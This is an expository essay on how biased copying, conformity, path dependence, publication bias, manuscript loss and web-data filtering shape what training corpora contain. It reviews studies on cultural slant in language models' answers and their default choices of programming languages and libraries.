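Bias can limit improvement along a transmission chain even when people can see the exact solution they inherit. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 480 people to feed nine plants on a screen, using up to 16 nutrients. The score for each round was 72, plus the number of plants fed times a random number between 60 and 100, minus points for each nutrient used: 2 for blue, 6 for yellow and 10 for red. Colour had no effect on growth,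 so the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, which scored 774 on average. Participants knew that luck affected the score but didn't know the formula or how many points each colour subtracted.

Each chain had four generations of three people. Everyone played six rounds and then wrote a piece of advice. People in later generations saw the advice and final scores of the three people before them, chose one to learn from, and could look at that person's solution for the rest of the task.

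Saral and colleagues ran 20 chains with grey plants and 20 with coloured ones, with identical payoffs. Scores rose by 17.2 points per generation with grey plants, but by only an estimated 2.7 points with coloured ones, which was not statistically significant. Many people in the coloured version matched nutrients to the plants' colours, such as giving red to a red plant and both red and blue to a purple one. This was the most common kind of solution they passed on, and it cost about five times as much as the best one.

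The extra cost was easy to miss. Based on the prices and the arrangement of the plants, the expected score for full matching is about 694, which is 80 points below the best solution. In a typical round, luck changes the score of a fully fed field by more than 80 points. A player using the best solution would therefore outscore one using full matching in only about 70% of rounds.

Scores were just as noisy with grey plants as with coloured ones, but people with grey plants tried an average of 5.4 different solutions in six rounds, compared with 4.6 for people with coloured plants. People passed on 240 solutions in each group. One matching solution accounted for 38 of those passed on with coloured plants, while no solution accounted for more than 7 with grey plants.

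Saral and colleagues also predicted, before collecting data, that people with grey plants would rely more on scores when choosing whom to learn from, but the results did not support this. People chose the highest scorer 72% of the time with grey plants and 78% with coloured ones, a difference that was not significant. So copying the most successful person is not always enough, because the people to choose from may all be doing much the same thing. It still seems to help, since an earlier version of the experiment that hid the scores during this choice found no significant improvement with either kind of plant.

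Four generations is a short time, and the results don't rule out slow progress with coloured plants. The 95% confidence interval for that progress runs from a loss of 6.8 points per generation to a gain of 12.2. The interval for the difference between the two versions is 1.0 to 28.1, which barely excludes zero. All the participants were English speakers aged 18 to 35, and many had probably played games in which matching colours does matter, so matching was a reasonable first guess. People have longer to learn outside the laboratory, but Saral and colleagues point out that feedback there is often later and noisier. They suggest that the same kind of appeal helps explain folk remedies such as treating a part of the body with a herb that resembles it.

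The advice players wrote is a small example of how this could reach a corpus. With coloured plants, their messages most often recommended matching, and were longer and more alike than the messages from the grey version. A model trained on them would learn from many similar recommendations of the worse method. These recommendations would not be independent evidence, because the writers shared a bias and most had also read advice from earlier players.

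### Conformity

People also copy methods simply because most others use them. Suppose each newcomer asks three people at random and adopts whatever at least two of them do. If 10% of people use a better method, its share falls to 2.8% in the next generation and 0.2% in the one after that. A method that starts at 60% rises to 65% in one generation, whether or not it is better.

A rare method can survive if newcomers seek out successful people. For the better method to stay at 10% in this example, each of its users has to be just over twice as likely to be asked as a non-user, and for it to stay at 1%, about six times as likely. A small improvement is unlikely to attract that much extra attention. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* similarly argues that if conformity dominated human learning, small innovations would never spread, however useful they were.

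Copying the majority is often sensible. If many people have tested the options for themselves, the most popular one is probably good, and a newcomer can choose it without repeating the tests. But popularity looks the same when most people have copied each other. A thousand tutorials for one method could come from a thousand people who compared it with the alternatives, or from a few who did and many who followed them.

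### Rules about writing

Some norms affect what people write down rather than what they do. The glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, faced punishment for taking their methods abroad, so they had good reason not to publish them. Scientific papers follow milder conventions, but in 1963 the biologist Peter Medawar complained that their standard format misrepresents the thinking behind the research by presenting the work as a tidy progress from observations to conclusions.

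Image captions are an unusually clear case because the instructions given to their writers survive. Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, reprint the instructions for three datasets. The rules for COCO, a large English collection, required people to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words. They prohibited mentioning unimportant details, giving anyone a proper name, and describing what might have happened earlier or might happen later.

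The last of these rules may partly explain why the captions Kamath and colleagues collected under COCO's instructions hardly ever mentioned time. Such a rule can't explain why captions from the wider web also rarely mention time, since nobody gave those writers instructions.

STAIR, a Japanese caption dataset for the same photographs, had different rules. Each caption had to be one sentence in a plain written style, without emotions or opinions. For the third dataset, Crossmodal3600, annotators imagined describing the picture to a visually impaired friend and included the background. The same person could therefore write three quite different captions for one photograph by following each dataset's instructions, and a model trained on the captions would not normally be given those instructions.

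### Cultural differences in description

People from different cultures notice different things in the same scene. In 2001 the psychologists Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed animated underwater scenes to Japanese and American participants and asked what they had seen. The Japanese participants said more about the background and relationships between things. Later researchers found a similar difference between Japanese and Canadian participants. It was larger in adults than in children, which suggests that people learn it.

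Berger and Ponti looked for such differences on a much larger scale. They took captions in 31 languages for the 3,600 photographs in Crossmodal3600, translated them into English, and used software to identify what each caption mentioned. They then calculated how often people mentioned a thing when it was visible. In every language, people usually mentioned animals, food and other people, and seldom mentioned jewellery or watches. Languages differed most in how often people mentioned the sky, followed by plants and mountains. Speakers of neighbouring or related languages tended to mention similar things, but the correlations were weak (0.34 for geography and 0.26 for ancestry).

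Crossmodal3600 had only two annotators per language, so an apparent national trait could reflect the habits of two people. Berger and Ponti compared English and Japanese more closely using COCO and STAIR, which have roughly five captions in each language for each of about 120,000 photographs. Japanese captions mentioned clothing 2.09 times as often as English ones and parts of the body 1.51 times as often. English captions mentioned pens and other writing tools 2.06 times as often, and buildings 1.42 times as often.

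Part of this could come from the instructions, because COCO's annotators were told to skip unimportant details, which may have included clothing, and STAIR's were not. But Japanese captions also mentioned clothing far more often in Crossmodal3600, where all annotators had the same instructions. The two comparisons have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly good evidence of a real difference. However, the English captions mentioned buildings more, and buildings are often in the background, so this does not simply repeat what Masuda and Nisbett found.

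How much people mention when describing a photograph depends on where it was taken as well as on who describes it. In all 31 languages, people mentioned more things in photographs from Japanese-speaking areas than in photographs from English-speaking areas. A collection with few pictures from Japan would therefore lose some of this detail even if it had many Japanese annotators.

### Whose answers models give

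The World Values Survey gives researchers a clear reference distribution for values, because samples of people in dozens of countries answer the same questions. Much of the work on language models measures how close their answers are to those of *WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. *Which Humans* (2023) found that GPT-3.5's resemblance to a population fell as the population's distance from these societies grew, with a correlation of −0.70. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the earlier study compared 1,000 of the model's answers to each question with survey data from 65 nations.

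One likely reason is that few training datasets come from Africa or South America. Who writes the text within each country may matter too. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* used survey answers from 268,992 people in 95 countries and found that more educated people were culturally closer to WEIRD societies. If educated people write more of the text, a corpus with equal amounts from every country would still lean toward WEIRD culture.

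Newer studies find a similar slant. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), when models were asked to answer as a "typical person", their answers fell among those of Catholic European countries on a standard map of survey values. The answers also varied much less than people's, so minority views within a country were under-represented. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements with survey data and found the closest match in WEIRD countries, although the model's answers varied with the language of the question.

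Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether changing the prompt would bring models' answers closer to people's. They put 101 survey questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' ordinary answers in English differed from people's answers by an average of 0.31 to 0.37. The table shows how much each kind of prompt reduced that gap, with negative numbers where the gap grew.

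| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Answer as someone from the country | Predict what someone there would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translating the question had little effect or made the results worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it worked no better than asking the model to play a role. The models evidently contain more information about other populations than their ordinary answers show, so part of the problem is which answer they give by default. The gains were largest for topics such as religion and gender roles, and smaller for trust in institutions and democracy.

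The gaps look larger than they are because each model gave one answer to a question on which people disagree. If 62% of a population says yes and the rest say no, a model that answers yes still has a gap of 0.38. The changes in the table are therefore more informative than the original gap.

Advice is closer than survey answers to what people look for in a model. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, framed for users in ten countries. Two other models rated the 840 answers on a scale from 1 (family or group first) to 5 (individual first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values as measured by the survey. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Advice on whether to challenge a manager,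 however, was 0.26 points more deferential than expected from the survey.

These gaps treat two different scales as one. The survey scores are averages on questions about subjects such as divorce and obedience, rescaled to run from 1 to 5, and a 3 on that scale need not mean the same as a 3 for a piece of advice. Japan was the only country with a negative gap, at −0.43, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training data. But Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, so advice that varied little between countries would give the same result.

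The slant may not come only from the corpus, because developers train models further after pretraining. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that two Chinese models, taken together, reflected Chinese values and two American models reflected American ones, but DeepSeek, one of the Chinese models, was closer to the American pattern on some measures. *Faithful or evasive?* cites work in which models grouped more by how developers had aligned them than by the developers' nationality. The results also depend on the test. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's answers to one values questionnaire were closer to Chinese values than to American ones, and another in which small changes in wording altered models' multiple-choice answers.

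The language of a prompt can also change a model's practical recommendations. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* gave models the same information about a friend's mental health in English and in Chinese. In English, the models judged the depression to be more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found the same pattern in people, so the models may have learned it from what people write in each language. The comparison does not show which recommendation would have helped the friend more.

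## Path dependence

*Path dependence* is the lasting effect of early choices on later ones, even when better options exist. It can occur without conformity or a shared bias. One of two equally good methods can come to dominate even if each newcomer copies one earlier person at random.

### An urn with two colours

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, which represent two methods that work equally well. Each newcomer copies a random predecessor, which is modelled by drawing a ball at random and putting it back with another of the same colour.

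The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The chance of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, and so is the chance of one of each. After n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). In the long run, red's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

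One colour therefore ends above 90% in a fifth of histories, and that colour is equally likely to be red or blue. A split of 97 to 3 or more extreme, as in the earlier example of two methods, occurs in 6% of all histories. If people had instead chosen by tossing a coin, each colour's share in a large group would almost always be close to half.

The share also settles early. Once the urn holds 80 red balls and 20 blue ones, red's final share has about a 95% chance of being within eight points of 80%. Someone who started counting then would see a stable majority, and more data would seem to confirm it.

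A better method can take a long time to become more common than a worse one. Suppose newcomers are 10% more likely to copy any given user of the better method than any given user of the worse one. The better method's share eventually approaches 100%, but after a million newcomers the worse method still has more users in about 22% of possible histories.

### Increasing returns

Real methods often improve as more people use them, because users find faults, write guides and build tools. The urn leaves out this improvement, but the economist Brian Arthur modelled its effects in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

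People arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each person gets, for example, 10 points from the technology they prefer or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier user of the one they choose. At first everyone follows their own preference, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random with each choice. If the lead passes 20, even people who prefer B get more points from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. With these numbers, one technology or the other wins permanently after an average of 441 people.

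The outcome can be worse for everyone, even without chance events. Suppose all users are alike, A starts at 10 points and gains 0.1 per user, and B starts at 8 and gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, and so on. After 100 users, A gives 20 points. B would have given 38 if the same people had chosen it, but the first person to try it now would get only 8.

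In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur expected history to contain a "fossil record" of abandoned technologies that could have matched or beaten the winners if they had been developed equally. These technologies are hard to recognise from a corpus. In the example, the corpus would describe a hundred refinements of A and one crude version of B, so even a fair comparison of what people had written down would favour A.

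Lock-in depends on the model's assumptions. If improvements run out, both technologies can survive. Some technologies get more expensive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does once the best dam sites are taken, and these tend to share a market. The model also assumes that nobody owns a technology, so nobody can offer early users of B a discount in the hope of later profits.

An early choice can also last without making anyone worse off. Clockwise clocks are no better or worse than anticlockwise ones. Arthur notes that some early clocks ran anticlockwise, including one in Florence cathedral, and that this convention disappeared after about 1550.

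### The QWERTY keyboard

It is much harder to tell whether the standard keyboard is a costly accident. The economic historian Paul David argued that it is in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the 1870s to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists then learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the machines most typists could use. David argued that this kept QWERTY in place long after jamming stopped being a problem, even though August Dvorak had designed a faster layout in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed paid for retraining within ten days of full-time work. Arthur repeated a report that Dvorak's layout was 35% faster.

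In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the evidence for Dvorak's layout and found it weak. The Navy tests had poor controls, and Dvorak, a naval officer at the time, may have run them himself. In a 1956 study for the US government, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout. They needed about 100 hours to regain their old speed, and after that they improved more slowly than typists who got extra practice on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY faced plenty of competition from other layouts early on.

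Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias too, so the tests on both sides are disputed. A large advantage for Dvorak now looks unlikely, but a small one is possible. If his layout were 5% faster and took 100 hours to learn, the time saved would make up for the time spent learning after about 2,100 hours of typing. That is about a year for a full-time typist, but more than 11 years for someone who types for half an hour a day. Most people could therefore be right to stay with QWERTY even if they would have been slightly better off learning Dvorak first.

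Liebowitz and Margolis mainly dispute the claim that the market made an expensive mistake, rather than the weaker claim that early choices last. A corpus can contain few alternatives to a standard even if keeping that standard was sensible for everyone who used it.

### Eight versions of one market

Nobody can rerun the 1870s to see whether another keyboard would have won, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a market for songs eight times in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked.

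A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the group that saw no download counts. In one version, the songs appeared in random order. In the other, people in the eight worlds saw the songs in a list sorted from most to least downloaded.

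Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so small samples can't explain all the variation. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

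Both effects were stronger when songs were listed in order of downloads. This may be partly because people were more likely to come across the songs at the top, since at least half the participants listened to no more than one song. The two versions also attracted different people, with women and girls making up 36% of participants in one and 74% in the other.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 people, reversed the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

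If methods behave like songs, popularity can help identify the very good and the very bad, but is a poor guide to the rest. Unlike songs, practical methods often have measurable results, which should help the better method, but they also improve with use, which helps whichever one got ahead first.

### Searching from an inherited solution

Early choices also affect where people look for improvements. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from early jet engines. Engineers had attached the turbine blades to their disc too close to the hot part of the blade. The disc overheated, so they had to make it from a heavy, expensive and less reliable steel. They took almost a decade to arrive at the simple solution of moving the attachment point further away.

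Derex and colleagues studied this kind of persistence with a wheel that rolls down a one-metre track. The wheel has four spokes, each with a weight that can go in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 arrangements. It runs fastest with the weights close to the axle, except for the top one, which should be slightly further out to give the wheel a better start.

People can improve this wheel without understanding it. The ASU News article *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* describes an earlier experiment with 14 chains of five people, in which each person saw the previous one's arrangements. By the end of the chains, the wheels were almost as fast as possible, but the last people understood them no better than the first. Letting people pass on written explanations didn't help, because most were wrong or incomplete and narrowed what the next person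 tried.

In the 2025 experiment, 160 people received one of four theories from an earlier participant, and 40 received none. According to one misleading theory, the wheel runs faster when the horizontal weights are closer to the axle than the vertical ones. Everyone then had five trial runs with accurate feedback on speed. At the end, 30% of the people who received the misleading theory gave it as their own explanation, compared with none of those who received no theory. For the correct theory, the figures were 45% and none.

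The pull towards intuitive designs can't explain this, because only one of the 40 people who weren't given a theory had suggested the misleading theory before seeing the wheel run. People given a theory tried as many different arrangements as the others, nearly five in five trials, but they tried different kinds. Those with the misleading theory tried an average of 3.1 balanced wheels and 1.6 unbalanced ones, so they had little chance to discover that an off-centre weight helps.

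The misleading theory did limited harm. People who received it improved more slowly, but their final wheels were not reliably worse than those of people who had no theory. They might also have abandoned the theory if they had been given more than five trials.

Perez and Derex (2026), in *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, tested whether people explore more when given a rule of thumb than when given a finished solution. They asked 400 adults, in chains of three generations, to assign eight guests to eight rooms in a way that satisfied the guests' unknown preferences. Some people received the previous person's arrangement, some received only a rule that two particular guests must be neighbours, and some received nothing. In ten trials, people given an arrangement tried an average of 7.8 different arrangements, compared with 9.15 for people given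 a rule and 9.13 for people given nothing. The gap was wider in the third generation.

This wider search did not lead to better scores. People in both groups did better than the first generation, and those who inherited an arrangement scored slightly higher over all ten trials. The two groups did not differ reliably on the last trial, and nobody found the best of the 40,320 possible arrangements. However, the share of correct rules rose over the generations only in chains that passed on rules. This increase might eventually produce better solutions, but three generations are too few to tell.

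An inherited idea may narrow the search more when it fixes more of the solution. The misleading theory concerned all four weights on the wheel, and a finished program fixes every part of the solution, but a rule about two guests leaves the other six free.

### Copying in programming contests

Code from programming contests provides a complete record of this process. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. Contestants had a week to write the best program for a problem too hard to solve exactly in the time available. Once an entry had a score, anyone could read and reuse its code.

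At first, people in most of the contests could see only their own entries, and their programs had little in common. Once they could see each other's work, they copied the leader. Half of all entries scored above 0.9 for similarity to the current leader, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 3.8% consisted mostly of new lines. The number of different lines in use fell as each contest went on.

Miu and colleagues divided entries into "tweaks", which changed the leading program slightly, and "leaps", which differed from it greatly. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one overall, but by 16 to one among entries that took the lead. A tweak was therefore about five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. Most leaps failed, some badly, but successful leaps improved the score about 11 times as much on average as successful tweaks. They therefore contributed roughly 40% of the total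 progress, although they made up only one in 17 of the new leaders.

Copying had large benefits too. The best final programs scored 40 times better than the first entries on average, and successful entries contained code from about 19 different people. There was no comparison group that couldn't copy, so there is no way to know whether more independent work would have found something better. Miu and colleagues warn that contestants may have neglected promising new ideas that did not immediately produce a leading entry.

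The entries contain 21.7 million lines of code but only 483,173 distinct lines, so a model trained on all the entries would process each distinct line about 45 times on average.

### Python and familiar libraries

When a request doesn't name a programming language, a language model has to choose one. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. On general programming tasks, every model used Python about 90% of the time or more.

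Twist and colleagues then asked the models to write the initial code for five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that has to react very quickly. Programmers usually prefer C, C++ or Rust for such work because these languages run faster and give more control over memory. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, or 58%. No model used Rust in any of its 100 attempts at each project.

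When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. The training data evidently included information about better options, but the models didn't apply it when writing code.

The models also favoured established libraries, or collections of ready-made code. For web servers, they used Flask, from 2010, in 88% of responses and FastAPI, from 2018, in 9%. They used pandas on 58% of computation tasks and its newer rival Polars on none. Twist and colleagues chose the rivals partly by how fast their popularity was growing on the code-sharing site GitHub, which doesn't prove that they were better. An older library also has more documentation and more people who can maintain code that uses it.

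The share of Python in public code may not fully explain models' preference for it. Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub until 2024, so Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers favoured it when selecting training data or in later training. Developers have a reason to favour Python because it is also the language most often used to test models' programming, according to *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026).

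Choosing Python may be sensible for a model even when another language suits the project better. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that the best models it tested solved 50% to 63% of hard problems in popular languages but at most 6% in less popular ones such as Erlang and Racket. This resembles Arthur's increasing returns. As more people write in a language, models have more examples to learn from and can give the next programmer better help with it, even if the language itself doesn't improve.

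Newer models also share defaults, but existing code easily overrides them. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents, including ones running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a small Python project to extend. They looked at six choices between equally valid options, such as whether to store an ID as a number or as text. Without examples to follow, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice. When all the existing code used the opposite option, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. The instructions had asked them to follow the project's conventions, which explains some of this result. Because the project was already in Python, the test can't show whether newer models still choose Python when free to choose.

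Agents working on real projects seldom introduce new tools either. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to public projects and found that only 1.3% added a new library. A model's defaults therefore probably matter most at the start of a project, when there is no existing code to follow.

Explicit instructions can break the pattern. Zhu and colleagues wanted agents to use the option that none of the existing code used. Two of the agents produced working code with it in 59 of 60 runs when a written rule gave it priority, in 38 of 60 when they had only a code example of it, and in none when they had no guidance.

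## Publication, preservation and data collection

Before a model can learn from a finished piece of work, somebody has to publish it, a copy has to survive, and a developer has to collect that copy. At each step, some work gets through because it is good and some for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Results that nobody writes up

*Publication bias* is the tendency for a study's result, rather than its quality, to affect whether researchers publish it. They are usually more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Suppose a treatment does nothing and 100 teams test it. By the usual statistical standard, about five will find an effect by chance. If 60% of those five publish but only 20% of the other 95 do, 3 of the 22 published studies will report an effect. That is 14% of published studies, compared with 5% of all the studies. Readers also can't see most of the studies that found no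 effect, just as chemists seldom see each other's failed reactions.

Normally nobody knows how many studies went unpublished. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found an exception in the US programme TESS. Researchers compete to have TESS run their survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, so a full list of the experiments exists. Franco and colleagues tracked what happened to 221 experiments conducted from 2002 to 2012, emailing the researchers behind more than 100 for which they could find no trace. They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the hypotheses, and null if the data failed to support most of them.

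| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Null | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |

Once authors had written a paper, its result made little difference to whether it was published. They published 64% of the papers with strong results and 59% of those with null results. Nearly all of the overall gap in publication rates arose before an editor saw the work.

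Journals may still be partly responsible for the missing null results. Researchers wrote papers on only 17 null results, and they may have chosen the ones with the best chance of publication. Of 26 researchers who explained why they had dropped a null result, 15 said they thought it had no chance of publication. Editors can therefore influence what researchers write up without rejecting it. Two other researchers, whose experiments had failed, later published support for their original hypotheses using smaller and less representative samples.

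Quality explains little of this pattern. Reviewers had approved every design in advance, and TESS required samples large enough to detect an effect.

*Registered reports* are meant to reduce publication bias. A journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and commits to publishing the paper whatever they find. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Publication bias may not account for the whole difference, because many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose the format when they expect a null result. Hundreds of journals now accept registered reports, but most of the papers they publish are still in the ordinary format,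 and so is most of the scientific text that a developer can collect.

### Counting lost books

Before printing, a story survived only if at least one handwritten copy did. In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) estimated how many medieval tales of chivalry and heroism in six languages have been lost. They used ecologists' method for estimating how many species a survey has missed, treating each story as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting.

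The method relies on the rarest sightings. If a survey finds many species only once, there are probably many more that it didn't find at all. If it finds nearly every species several times, it has probably missed few. Kestemont and colleagues counted 799 surviving stories, of which 326 exist in one manuscript and 143 in two. The estimated number of missing stories is

f₁² / (2f₂) = 326² / (2 × 143) ≈ 372

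where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of stories with one and two manuscripts. About 1,170 stories would then have existed, of which 68% survive.

The formula follows from a simple model in which there were N equally rare stories and the number of surviving manuscripts per story follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. Then Ne⁻ᵐ stories have no surviving manuscript, Nme⁻ᵐ have one, and N(m²/2)e⁻ᵐ have two. Squaring the number with one and dividing by twice the number with two gives Ne⁻ᵐ, the number of missing stories. If some stories were rarer than others, the formula tends to give too low a figure, so 372 is best read as a minimum.

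An extension of the method estimates that 9% of the manuscripts survive. Historians had estimated about 7% for manuscripts in general by checking how many books listed in medieval library catalogues still exist. The two methods use different evidence, so their rough agreement is reassuring.

| Language | Surviving stories | Estimated share of stories surviving | Estimated share of manuscripts surviving |
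|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 188 | 81% | 19% |
| German | 128 | 79% | 15% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 77% | 17% |
| French | 222 | 54% | 5% |
| Dutch | 75 | 49% | 8% |
| English | 69 | 39% | 5% |

Many manuscripts were lost for reasons unrelated to their content. Libraries burned, and bookbinders cut up parchment to strengthen the spines of other books. One surviving fragment had been used to stiffen a bishop's mitre. The catalogue studies suggest that about 20% of expensive manuscripts survived, so a costly binding or good pictures probably improved a manuscript's chances.

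The number of copies mattered too. If each manuscript independently has a 9% chance of surviving, a story with ten copies has a 61% chance and a story with 50 copies has a 99% chance. Copies in the same library could burn together, so the real chances would have differed. Kestemont and colleagues suggest that French literature lost many stories because a few were very popular and many others had few copies. Irish and Icelandic scribes spread their copying more evenly across stories. Popular stories were therefore more likely to survive. They were presumably better on average, but popularity also depends on fashion and early luck.

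The same method could in principle estimate how many solutions a corpus lacks, but it needs roughly independent sightings, and tutorial writers copy from each other. Developers also delete many of the duplicates that the method would count. It also cannot count solutions that nobody ever found, since those had no chance of being seen.

### Web pages that disappear

Web pages disappear much faster than parchment. In *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues checked nearly a million pages that had been online at some point between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter were no longer accessible. The share was 38% for pages collected in 2013 and already 8% for pages collected in 2023.

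Those figures describe the live web, and a page that has disappeared from it may still be available for training. Chapekis and colleagues took their sample from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has saved copies of web pages since 2008 and is the usual starting point for a training corpus. The archive therefore still had copies of the pages they found missing. Pages that vanished before any archive saved them are a more serious loss, and a sample drawn from an archive can't include them.

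### From a web crawl to a corpus

A crawler is a program that downloads pages and follows their links to find more. Each recent Common Crawl snapshot contains about 2.7 billion downloads. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) could extract at least 500 characters of main text from 58% of these downloads. Most of the rest contained little besides menus, login forms and similar material.

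The next step is usually to identify each page's language, using a classifier that has learned which letter sequences are typical of each language. In the August 2026 snapshot, 36% of the pages with enough text were only in English, 37% contained no English, and 25% mixed English with another language. About 5% of people speak English as their first language.

Text in small languages is hard to collect even when it exists online. Suppose one page in a million is in a certain language, and a language classifier wrongly assigns one in 10,000 of all other pages to it. About 100 pages will be mislabeled for every correct one, so a developer who wants clean text has to discard nearly everything the classifier assigns to that language. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) adapted their filters to each language to build *FineWeb2*, an open corpus of five billion documents in more than 1,000 languages.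 Most of the world's roughly 7,000 living languages are missing from it, and for many of the smallest languages it includes, much of the text comes from Wikipedia and translations of the Bible.

Developers then remove near-duplicates. For the earlier English corpus FineWeb (2024), Penedo and colleagues split each page into overlapping runs of five words. The overlap between two pages is the number of runs found in both, divided by the number found in either. Comparing billions of pages directly would take too long, so a program assigns a random number to every possible run and stores only the lowest number for each page. The chance that two pages have the same lowest number equals their overlap.

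FineWeb's program repeats this with 112 sets of random numbers, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight lowest numbers in any group match. It catches a pair with 75% overlap with probability 1 − (1 − 0.75⁸)¹⁴, or about 77%, and a pair with 50% overlap only about 5% of the time. A thousand tutorials that explain one method in different words would all remain, so this step reduces repeated wording but does little about repeated methods.

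Removing duplicates can also lower quality. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all the snapshots at once, they deleted about 90% of the oldest snapshot. A model trained on the remaining 10% did worse than one trained on text from the deleted 90%. Pages that stay online from one snapshot to the next, or that other people copy, seem to be better than average. FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot, and FineWeb2 uses the number of duplicates to help decide how often to repeat a document.

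### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

The last major step is quality scoring. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary Common Crawl pages from text it assumed was good: books, Wikipedia, and web pages linked from popular Reddit posts. A page scored well if its words resembled the words in those sources.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, scored higher. The separate effects were small. Average scores were about one point higher in areas where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, or where home values were twice as high. Together, the school and area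 characteristics explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. Gururangan and colleagues didn't test instructions, but people often use these pronouns when writing practical advice, so a filter like this could remove useful descriptions of methods because of their style.

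The scores also bore little relation to other measures of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. For 12,100 essays from an English exam, the filter's scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks and depended mostly on which question the student had answered. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

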